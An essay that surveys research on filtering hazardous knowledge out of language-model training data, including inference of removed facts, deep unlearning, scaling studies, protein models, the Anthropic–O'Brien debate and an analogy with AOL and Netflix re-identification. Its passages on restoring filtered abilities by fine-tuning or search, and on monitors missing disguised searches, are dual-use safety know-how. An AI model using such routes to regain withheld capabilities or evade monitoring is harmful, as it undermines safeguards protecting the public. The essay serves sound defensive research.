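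No single distance identifies a city. If City 50337 is about 5,840 km from New York, it could be anywhere on a circle around New York. If it is also about 6,480 km from Nairobi, it must be at one of the two points where the circles cross, which are Paris and a spot in the Atlantic off Senegal. A distance of about 9,700 km from Tokyo rules out the Atlantic spot, which is some 4,000 km further from Tokyo. Treutlein and colleagues made the problem harder by adding small errors to the distances and using only named cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

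They trained ten models this way, each with different numbers for the cities. When asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a food eaten in the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. None of the training examples had mentioned food or named a hidden city, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

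The models seem to have made the inference during training. A model without this training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance examples in its prompt, again with no written reasoning.

But GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so the fine-tuning only had to connect a number to a city the model could locate and describe. Picking one city from a thousand it might plausibly name takes about 10 bits of information, and the fine-tuning data had 5,045 examples for each numbered city. If a developer had removed every mention of Paris before the model was first trained, the distances would still lead to a spot in northern France. But the model could not work out the name of the city there or what was in its museums, because a model can infer only what the remaining facts determine.

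Treutlein and colleagues tested less familiar answers by training models on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions. The models could often write down the function, even when it had a large, randomly chosen constant, as in x + 883, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. The models could also combine weak evidence from many examples. After training on individual coin flips, they showed some ability to distinguish a coin that landed heads 70% of the time from one that landed heads 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. Their direct answers were often wrong, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probability it gave to "0.8".

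Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, because those would require much more complex reasoning. The training sets in their experiments also consisted entirely of relevant clues, whereas in a pretraining corpus the clues are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. They added that the greater variety of a real corpus might help a model as well as hinder it.

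### Larger models and written reasoning

Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5 on the four kinds of task where they compared the two. They warn that the models may differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence that the ability grows with scale.

Later studies have tested whether models can combine two facts without writing down the step in between. Suppose one training document states that Marta's closest friend is Yusuf, and another states that Yusuf was born in Lima. A model that has learned both facts should be able to say where Marta's closest friend was born. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with invented facts that four models, including GPT-4o, learned separately through fine-tuning. All four recalled the individual facts perfectly. They answered new two-step questions well when they could write out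 their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

GPT-3.5 could answer the food question about the hidden cities, which also takes two steps, probably because its earlier training had covered what people eat in France and it had to connect only one new fact to that knowledge. The invented facts, by contrast, were all new to the models.

More recently, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of different sizes on questions about a person's birth year that required them to first work out, without writing anything down, which other person's birth year they needed. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50% accuracy. Even their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The researchers expect three-step questions to require still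 larger training runs. The result shows that models need a lot of training before they can reason this way without writing out the steps, but developers now train much larger models than these, so it doesn't show the limit of that ability.

These limits make it less likely that a model will piece together a removed fact during training without anyone noticing. They offer less protection once someone has the model and can let it reason in writing, because written reasoning makes a two-step deduction easy if the question points to both steps. The question in the example mentions Marta and her closest friend, which gives the model a starting point. But someone trying to recover a removed fact might not know which surviving facts are relevant. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which imply nothing of interest.

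### Forgetting a fact but keeping its premises

The same problem arises in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Suppose a model knows that Elena is Marco's mother, that Marco and Sofia are full siblings, and that Elena is Sofia's mother. If a developer makes it forget only that Elena is Sofia's mother, anyone can still deduce this from the other two facts.

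*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning and defines a stricter goal. Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, k the fact to forget, U the facts that the unlearning method removes, and R a set of deduction rules. The method achieves *deep unlearning* if k does not follow from the remaining facts, K ∖ U, under the rules in R. In the example, the model must also forget either that Elena is Marco's mother or that Marco and Sofia are siblings.

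The number of other facts the model has to forget grows with the number of ways to deduce the target fact. If ten pairs of facts each imply it, and no fact belongs to two pairs, the model has to forget at least ten other facts. A developer would therefore look for the smallest set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, report that unlearned facts can often still be recovered through several steps of reasoning. When they also removed selected supporting facts, the unlearning was much more thorough and the models kept their general usefulness.

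A pretraining filter may do better than a method that targets one fact at a time, because it deletes whole documents, and a paper that states a fact often also gives the evidence for it. But the developer may deliberately keep textbooks that contain the same evidence.

### From single facts to procedures

Family relations are well suited to deduction because a few exact rules connect them. Much technical knowledge comes from experiments instead, and a model can't recover an experiment's result if the remaining text doesn't determine it, however well the model reasons. The usual dose of a medicine, for example, comes from trials on patients. A model that had read every chemistry and anatomy textbook, but nothing about those trials, might estimate a plausible range but could not deduce the dose.

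In the experiments, models also recovered only small things, such as the name of a city, a short formula, a date or a passage of up to about 250 tokens. None recovered a long practical procedure, where errors would add up. Suppose a model could reconstruct each step of a 20-step recipe 56% of the time, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the hidden cities. If the errors were independent, it would get the whole recipe right about once in 110,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. A cook who could taste the dish after each step would do much better by correcting mistakes before going on.

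### Tests on filtered models

No published study appears to have removed a body of technical knowledge from a pretraining corpus, left in facts that imply parts of it, and then tested whether the filtered model could work those parts out. The closest evidence is that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the hidden-option questions, which suggests that they had not inferred many of the answers during training. But the models could not reason in writing during that test, and the team did not establish whether the remaining text implied the answers.

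Models trained on old books could provide a fuller test without any dangerous material, because the cutoff date filters out later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Its developers avoided the newest software for turning scanned pages into text, because it can insert modern facts. Researchers could give such a model the physics or medicine of the 1920s and ask it to derive a later result.

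*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several of these models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. Talkie scores 1.138 on text from before its cutoff and 1.605 on later text, an increase of 41%. But the increase is almost the same, 42%, for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Later text is full of new names and events that no one could have deduced in advance, so a model could derive an important discovery and still predict that text badly.

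## Does filtering still help when models are stronger and can search?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered from memory or from a passage in the prompt. Developers now train models hundreds of times larger, which search the web and work through problems in writing. Anthropic, a leading developer, considered filtering to protect against chemical and biological weapons but decided not to rely on it.

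### Anthropic's objection and O'Brien's reply

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained the decision in a post on X. He granted that filtering, unlike other safeguards, would still work if someone stole the weights or tricked the model out of refusing. But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do in those fields.

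Removing more text had mixed results. Wei thought further research could have improved the results, but expected that an effective filter would have to remove such a broad range of biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen requests and answers, partly because it can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them.

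Wei gave no figures, so this account is hard to compare with the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported from the same company. The two may not conflict, because the 33% reduction corresponds to a fall of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, which someone could fairly call a relatively small effect.

O'Brien replied in the first half of 2026 that such anecdotes are useful but leave too much unanswered to count as evidence for or against filtering. O'Brien asked how much dangerous knowledge the models lost compared with useful knowledge of related subjects, whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic tested the models with textbook questions or with longer tasks designed by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

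O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In O'Brien's own study, adding extra general biology text made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. That study is the best public evidence against Wei's claim that an effective filter must remove a great deal of science. But its general tests used school and college questions, which can't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to someone developing a vaccine.

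O'Brien and Wei were also thinking about different products. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, where it can screen every request, so a filter is worthwhile only if it adds enough to that protection. Open-weight models lack that protection, so Wei's reasons could justify leaving Claude's training text unfiltered without justifying the same choice for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

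### A filtered model for most people and a full one for scientists

O'Brien suggested a way to filter training text without depriving scientists of the knowledge it removes. The developer would train one model on filtered text, then train a copy of it further on the deleted documents. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might contain about as much biology as a first-year doctoral student knows. Biologists and others who need more could register for the full version.

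Neil Rathi and Alec Radford propose something similar in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, which suggests that a developer could restore the deleted material at reasonable cost, but they expect doing so to remain expensive for an attacker.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The paper argues that training a separate frontier model for each group of users would cost too much. O'Brien's plan avoids most of that cost by sharing the long first stage of training between two models, but the developer still has to store and run both.

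Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both versions from a single model. They added a small group of neurons for each sensitive subject and trained the model to store knowledge of the subject mainly in that group. Deleting the group removed most of the knowledge. With four subjects, each either present or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

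Anthropic already gives some users wider access by a simpler route than training a second model. In its list of safeguards for more dangerous models, Anthropic states that it exempts some users from the classifiers that restrict answers, so a vetted biologist can use the full model. But everyone else uses a model that contains the same knowledge, and the classifiers have to stop every attempt to reach it.

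### What happens as models grow?

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computation when the filter deleted whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 of the computation when it removed individual tokens. Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models.

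Rathi and Radford increased training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A thirtieth of the computation therefore corresponds to a model with about 330 million parameters, less than a fifth as large. The figure of 7,000 is less certain because it extrapolates beyond the models they trained. By the same rule, their smallest model used only about 870 times less computation than their largest.

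Roland and colleagues extended the trend to 5 billion parameters. They measured filtering with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = (training steps the unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model on a subject) / (training steps the unfiltered model needs to reach its own final performance on that subject).

A ratio of 1 means the filter had no effect. A ratio of 0.4 means the filtered model predicts text on the subject only as well as the unfiltered model did 40% of the way through its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, the ratio for stories about deadlines was still 0.65 for a model that had seen none of them. The remaining stories contained most of what the model needed to predict such a story, like grammar and the way stories usually go.

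In the larger experiment, the filtered models' training data included virology but excluded cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The models' compute ratio on the excluded subjects fell as they grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve at every subject mainly by learning how language works in general. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their further improvement must come from text about the subject itself.

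The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better. But Roland and colleagues expected some of this improvement because they gave the attacker about half a million tokens regardless of model size, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and they measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks.

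All these comparisons measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, which can widen even while the filtered models improve. Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A developer who wants to know whether a filtered model could help someone make a weapon needs to know how much that model can do, and can't tell this from the size of the gap alone.

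Missed documents become more of a concern as the training corpus grows. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the unwanted text, and the developer moves to a corpus 50 times as large with the same share of unwanted text. The 2% that the filter misses is now as much unwanted text as the smaller corpus contained before filtering. If it were equally varied, the large filtered model could learn as much from it as the small unfiltered model did. A large unfiltered model would have seen 50 times as much unwanted text, so a study comparing the two large models could report that filtering had become more effective.

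Rathi and Radford worry that the gap might eventually shrink, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool. Roland and colleagues found that missed documents matter even for small models. When they left half the training data unlabelled, so that the filter let all of that half through, their 800-million-parameter models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects. They ran this test at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models are more sensitive to missed documents.

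No published study appears to have followed the trend beyond 5 billion parameters. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to run one but lacked the computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The review adds that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and have to start again.

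### Working it out or looking it up

Some people discussing Wei's post online thought a capable model would work out what the filter had removed. One argued that because people invented these technologies once, a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again. Others objected that nobody had produced evidence of this. Rediscovery is possible in principle, but the original inventors could run experiments, and a model with only the remaining text can't.

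Looking something up is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the right abstract, and a search tool can fetch that abstract. If a user asks a model that has learned no medicine for the usual adult dose of paracetamol, the model can find a patient leaflet and read out the answer. Filtering offers little protection here, because the fact is public and the question already contains the words to search for.

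A search tool is less useful to a model that hasn't learned what to look for. Suppose a user describes feeling tired and cold and putting on weight. A model that has learned medicine might link these symptoms to an underactive thyroid and look up the right blood test. A model that hasn't would have to search for the symptoms and assess many pages on a subject it was never taught.

Rathi and Radford's largest models, which had lost nearly all medicine and had no search tool, could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". O'Brien and colleagues' models were larger and had kept their general biology, which probably helped them understand the abstracts. These results suggest that a search tool could replace a missing fact more easily than a missing field. No published study appears to have tested this by giving search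 tools to filtered models of different sizes.

Searching also gives the developer more chances to notice misuse. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would stay useful even if advanced models could overcome it, because the models would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject. A monitoring program could read that reasoning, along with the searches. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching any one suspicious step, a model that answers from memory in one step goes undetected 70% of the time. A model that needs ten steps goes undetected about 3% of the time, assuming the monitor's mistakes are independent. In practice they often aren't, because a monitor that misses one disguised search may miss the next for the same reason.

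This argument gives a company that runs its own models a reason to use both filtering and classifiers, which Wei treated as alternatives. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the user can connect any search tool and run the model without a monitor.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, note that most leading developers report some filtering for safety. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues observed that no developer described how it filtered, how much text it had removed, and what effect this had.

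OpenAI was relatively specific about how it filtered training data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter thoroughly but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, which Fortune attributes to competition and worries about copyright.

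One participant in the online discussion claimed that Anthropic had already filtered Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the company's danger threshold for such weapons, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic defines this threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use these weapons.

The second part of the claim agrees with Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which states that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The first part remains unconfirmed. The card says that the training data went through "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification and the removal of duplicates, but classification could mean filtering out weapons text or only removing spam. Anthropic used nearly the same wording for a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even if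 the company did filter Opus 4's training data, the uncertainty about the threshold would not show that the filter had failed, because nobody outside the company knows how an unfiltered Opus 4 would have performed.

In October 2026, Moonshot reported how removing cybersecurity data affected its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The company puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the data from both the training corpus and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding. In Moonshot's controlled test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version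 without these measures.

If the score is the share of tasks completed, the model failed about twice as often as before but still completed four in five. That result is closer to Wei's "relatively small effects" than to the near-chance scores in O'Brien and colleagues' study. The subject may explain much of the difference. Breaking into software draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the biology questions were about particular findings in specialist papers. A single pair of scores can't separate the effect of the subject from those of model size and filter quality.

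Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. By that standard, the model's score of 81% matters more than the 9.5-point drop, and it should be compared with the scores of models attackers can already download. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous one.

### Models that learn from proteins and genomes

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A model trained on many proteins, each written as a string of letters, can learn to predict a missing letter or estimate whether changing one will stop the protein from working. Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of these models, which is a particular risk when the weights are public.

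One such model, Evo 2, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Another, ESM3-open, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that it became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse with other proteins. Sequences are easier to filter than web pages because public databases record which organism each sequence comes from.

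In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to see how filtering works at different model sizes. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database. They scored each model on how well it ranked mutations by their effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

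| Gain in ranking score from the smallest model to the largest | Unfiltered | All viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models still improved on viral proteins, but on average only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened with size, as it had with text. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and several other families showed almost none.

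These experiments also bear on whether models can work out what a filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. The models evidently needed examples from a family to do well on it and could not readily make up for missing ones with data from other families. Further training on non-viral data restored part of the lost ability, but it helped the unfiltered model more. None of these models can reason in writing or search, so we can infer little from this result about a general-purpose model that can.

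Restoring the lost ability by further training on the missing data cost under $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but it is less clear whether larger models need more retraining relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of the original number of training tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as their text models grew. Black and others (2025) had also improved some of Evo 2's abilities with the excluded viruses. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back.

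The $80 does not include the work of finding suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped this work would be the main obstacle for someone attacking a filtered language model, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to restrict access to the models or to the data. Restricting the data would work best for unpublished sequences, since people already have copies of the rest.

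## Where does the comparison with anonymisation hold, and where does it break?

The argument from precedent has two more premises. One is that filters, like anonymisers, screen material item by item and leave related text behind. The other is that the conditions that made re-identification easy and possible to verify also hold for hazardous knowledge.

Filters do judge material item by item, but most of them delete more of each item than an anonymiser does. AOL removed Thelma Arnold's name and published her searches. Deleting whole documents is more like leaving some users out of the release altogether, and nobody could have found Arnold in a file without her searches. Blacking out the dangerous words in a paper and training on the rest would be the closest match to what AOL did. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's token-level filter works roughly like that, yet in their experiments it suppressed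 medical knowledge far more than deleting whole documents did, so resembling anonymisation does not by itself make a filter weak.

Some of the conditions for re-identification carry over to filtered models and others don't.

| Condition | Anonymised records | Filtered model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful content helps the attacker | Rare ratings single people out | General science helps a model use facts it is given | Yes, but less strongly |
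| The publisher has to guess what attackers know | Blogs, IMDb pages, colleagues' memories | Papers, search tools, other models | Yes |
| Nobody can recall the release | People still have the AOL files | People keep copies of the weights | Yes, though old models lose value |
| Little information is missing | About 33 bits pick out anyone alive | A procedure needs many facts in order, and practical skill | No |
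| The attacker can check the result | A strong match stands out in the data | Often only by trying it | Rarely for laboratory work, more often for software |
| The release contains the secret | Yes | Only if the filter missed it or the remaining text implies it | Mostly no |

### What carries over

The details that made Netflix's data worth publishing also identified its subscribers. Keeping only the popular films would not have solved the problem, because unpopular items make up most of the entries in data of this kind, as Narayanan and Shmatikov point out. Dwork and Roth (2013) note more generally, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, that richer records are more useful but also contain more combinations of details that single somebody out.

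Developers face a similar conflict over general biology, which they keep so that a model can be useful in schools and hospitals. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use that background when the prompt included the right abstract. But the biology left in the corpus mainly helped the models use facts that someone else supplied, while the ratings left in the Netflix data were enough to single out a subscriber.

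An anonymiser also has to guess what attackers know. Netflix apparently left out ratings that were already public on its website, but Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that subscribers' friends could see their other ratings and many subscribers were happy to share them. A developer who deletes papers on a subject from the training data likewise protects only against people who can't get those papers. The developer also doesn't know what researchers will publish next year, or which other models an attacker will use to make up for what the filtered one lacks.

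Nobody can take back a published file or model, and attackers can keep improving their methods. Ko and colleagues' agent identified AOL users 20 years after the release, and someone with a copy of a filtered model could fine-tune it on better data in 2046. But models go out of date faster than personal secrets. The AOL files may be the only place where a stranger can read what Arnold searched for in 2006. An attacker in 2046 would probably ignore a model from 2026 and use a newer one. The lasting risk from a filtered model therefore depends partly on whether developers filter the training text of later models.

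### How much is missing, and how can an attacker check it?

Picking one person out of everyone alive takes about 33 bits of information, and picking one out of Netflix's subscribers took about 22. An attacker who identified a subscriber could learn far more than that from the subscriber's record. An average record held 209 ratings, each with a score from one to five and a date within a six-year period. A score and a date together can hold up to 13.4 bits, so the record could contain about 2,800 bits, even without counting which films the person had rated. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this kind of success an "amplification of background knowledge".

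Identifying a record reveals the rest of its contents, but working out part of a filtered procedure doesn't reveal the rest, because the model doesn't contain it. Suppose a filter removed all text about making a certain cheese, and the recipe involves 20 decisions, such as how warm to keep the milk and how long to press the curd. With eight sensible options for each, picking the right recipe from the 8²⁰ possible ones takes 60 bits. Putting 20 steps in the right order could take up to 61 more.

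These figures are too high for most real procedures. A model trained on text about milk and bacteria can rule out many of the options and infer that curd has to form before it can be pressed. Many recipes may also make a decent cheese. If a million do, finding any one of them takes about 20 fewer bits.

A cheesemaker also needs practical skill, such as knowing how firm the curd should feel before cutting it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge, and that misuse may also require abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. But a lack of skill hinders someone with an unfiltered model too, so it is a reason to worry less about both kinds of model and doesn't make the filter more effective.

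The Netflix attackers could judge a match from the data alone, because the best record for one IMDb user scored 28 standard deviations above the next. A cheesemaker trying to reconstruct a missing recipe has to test each guess by making the cheese. If each batch takes three months and shows only whether the whole recipe worked, someone making one batch at a time can test four recipes a year, enough to recover 2 bits of missing information. A programmer trying to reconstruct a deleted sorting method can run a test every second, or about 31.5 million a year, enough to recover about 25 bits. Slow testing therefore protects laboratory knowledge much more than software knowledge, because an attacker can often see at once whether software works.

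Feedback on each step would help the cheesemaker even more than speed. If the cheesemaker could see a clear result from each decision before making the next, seven tests per decision would be enough, or 140 for the whole recipe. Without that feedback, the cheesemaker might have to try up to a billion billion combinations.

### If the attacker already has the secret, what does the model add?

In the Netflix attack, the release contained the private ratings, and the attackers used IMDb to attach names to them. A model trained on filtered text usually lacks the hazardous information itself, so an attacker must already have the right papers or be able to find them. The exceptions are facts that the filter missed and facts that can be inferred from the remaining text. In experiments, models have inferred only small things, such as the name of a city.

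O'Brien and colleagues argued in their study that the model then adds little, because people can search for themselves. O'Brien has since moved towards the opposite view, that finding a paper is only the start of the work. Someone who has collected a dozen Italian papers on cheese still has to translate them, decide which to believe when they conflict, and find out why the first batch of cheese was bitter. A model can help with all of this using general skills that the filter was meant to preserve.

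Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that makes the disagreement more precise. It compares how strongly an attacker believes the correct forbidden answer before and after consulting a model:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

The first factor gives little weight to answers the attacker still thinks unlikely. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% both multiply the attacker's belief by nine, but the second counts 100 times as much.

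Someone choosing among four answers might start out 25% sure of the right one and become 90% sure after asking a model with a search tool. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.15. But if finding and reading the same web page themselves would have made them 85% sure, the model added only 0.05. The study's original view therefore seems right for a single public fact.

The measure can't show how much a model adds to longer projects, because it needs a question with a definite answer. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts can't show this either, because it compared models with each other rather than people working with and without a model. If the model turns out to add a great deal, filtering will have failed for a reason that the AOL and Netflix cases did not predict.

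### Can differential privacy protect knowledge?

Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude from a decade of attacks that privacy should rest on provable guarantees, and that publishers should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals. Dwork, one of the computer scientists who devised differential privacy, writes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011) that earlier methods, including those used by AOL and Netflix, could not do this because the privacy goals themselves were flawed. They were "syntactic, ad hoc", and could not handle outside information. A rule such as deleting every document with two listed terms has the same weakness, because a developer can follow it perfectly and still leave the hazardous knowledge in the corpus.

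Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a release reveals, and in a training corpus the natural equivalent of a record is a document. By this standard, a filter that always removes a certain document does better than any training method with a positive ε. The developer trains on the same remaining text whether or not the document was in the original corpus, so every possible model is exactly as likely in both cases, and ε for that document is 0. (This is strictly true only if the document affects nothing else. It is not true if the developer also trains the classifier on the document, or adds another document to replace it.)

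The documents a filter keeps can still imply the information in one it deletes. Suppose a filter deletes the only page that gives the year in which Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. If another page says he was born in August 1881, and a third says he made the discovery in September, aged 47, a reader can work out that the year was 1928. A model trained on the remaining pages can still give the year, even though the deleted page had no influence on it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes between removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing what a trained model produces, and a filter does only the first.

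Differential privacy was never meant to prevent such conclusions. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even without her records in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding also helps Mary, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy limits what the study reveals about her own record but lets everyone learn that smoking causes cancer, which is the purpose of the research.

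A developer who filters hazardous text has the opposite priorities. The developer wants to hide a general fact that a paper reports, and hardly cares whether a user discovers that the paper was in the corpus. Differential privacy is designed to let users learn general facts.

The limit also weakens quickly when a fact appears in many documents. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* extends the limit to groups. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so changing c records multiplies it by at most e^(εc). With ε = 0.1, one document can raise a probability by about 10.5%, and a hundred documents on the same subject can raise it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that the model would otherwise give once in 100,000 attempts could then appear 22% of the time.

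Dwork expected the limit to "disintegrate with increasing group size", because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. A developer could compensate with a smaller ε, but limiting the combined effect of all 24,453 of the specialists' biology papers to a factor of e would require an ε of about 0.00004 per paper. Training would then need so much noise that the model would probably learn very little about anything.

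Google has trained a language model with 1 billion parameters using differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an extra probability of about one in 9 billion allowed on top of the limit that ε sets. According to the paper, the model has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many.

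Even a single paper might get little protection, because Google's software split long documents into several sequences. A paper of 8,000 tokens fills about eight sequences, and the group limit for eight sequences is e¹⁶, or nearly 9 million. The model also performed much worse than models trained without this protection. It did about as well on standard tests as an old version of GPT-2, which put it roughly five years behind them.

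Sinha and McKenna gave the model 50-token extracts from its training documents and found no detectable sign that it had memorised the next 50 tokens. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorise. They accept that the result is consistent with a guarantee for individual records. That guarantee gives much less protection to a passage repeated in many sequences.

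### Guarantees about knowledge itself

Developers would prefer to promise that nobody can learn a hazardous fact from the model. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed a similar goal for databases, that nobody should be able to use one to learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can achieve a natural version of this goal.

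Dwork illustrates the problem with the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. An attacker who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height. After consulting a database of average heights, the attacker can calculate it exactly, even if Gross isn't in the database.

The proof turns this example into a general method. Someone who knows the database takes the useful answers it will give, converts them into random-looking bits, and scrambles a secret with them. The scrambled secret is useless alone, but anyone who can consult the database can produce the same bits and unscramble it. This works as long as the answers are hard enough to predict without the database. Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient of a message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork explains that a database has no such key because the user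 and the attacker are the same person.

A model that can explain chemistry to students can also explain it to attackers, so an outside hint could work in the same way. For example, a filter might remove every custard recipe, but an attacker might have a note that reads "heat to ten degrees above the usual temperature for pasteurising milk". A model that can supply the temperature dairies commonly use, 72°C, can complete the instruction. But in the proof, somebody who already knows the secret prepares the hint, and the theorem doesn't show that attackers will find such hints in practice. General science is also public, so the attacker could look up the temperature without the model.

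Researchers have therefore tried to prove more limited guarantees. One is deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can deduce a forgotten fact from the facts a model retains. The test in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* assumes a complete list of relevant facts and of the rules that connect them, which no one has for a subject like biology. The researchers found real databases too incomplete, so they invented a network of 100 people with 400 family relationships and 48 rules. They used four unlearning methods on four models to remove one fact at a time. The methods either left enough facts to deduce the target or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts.

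Wang and colleagues search the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, so they don't need a ready-made list. They ask the model about related people and things, and look in its internal calculations for names that its answers leave out. After checking which chains support the target, they choose a set of facts to remove that breaks every chain with as little forgetting as possible. If two chains share a fact, for example, making the model forget that one fact may be enough. The search takes about 80 seconds per target, but it can miss chains, and the method offers no guarantee about those.

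Glukhov and colleagues come closest to adapting differential privacy, and they compare today's safeguards with early anonymisation. The safeguards they mean are filters that screen the questions put to a model and its answers, not filters that remove training text. They argue that screening each answer separately ignores what several harmless answers reveal together. Someone who isn't allowed to ask when Rosa was born could instead ask how old she was when she left school and what year she left.

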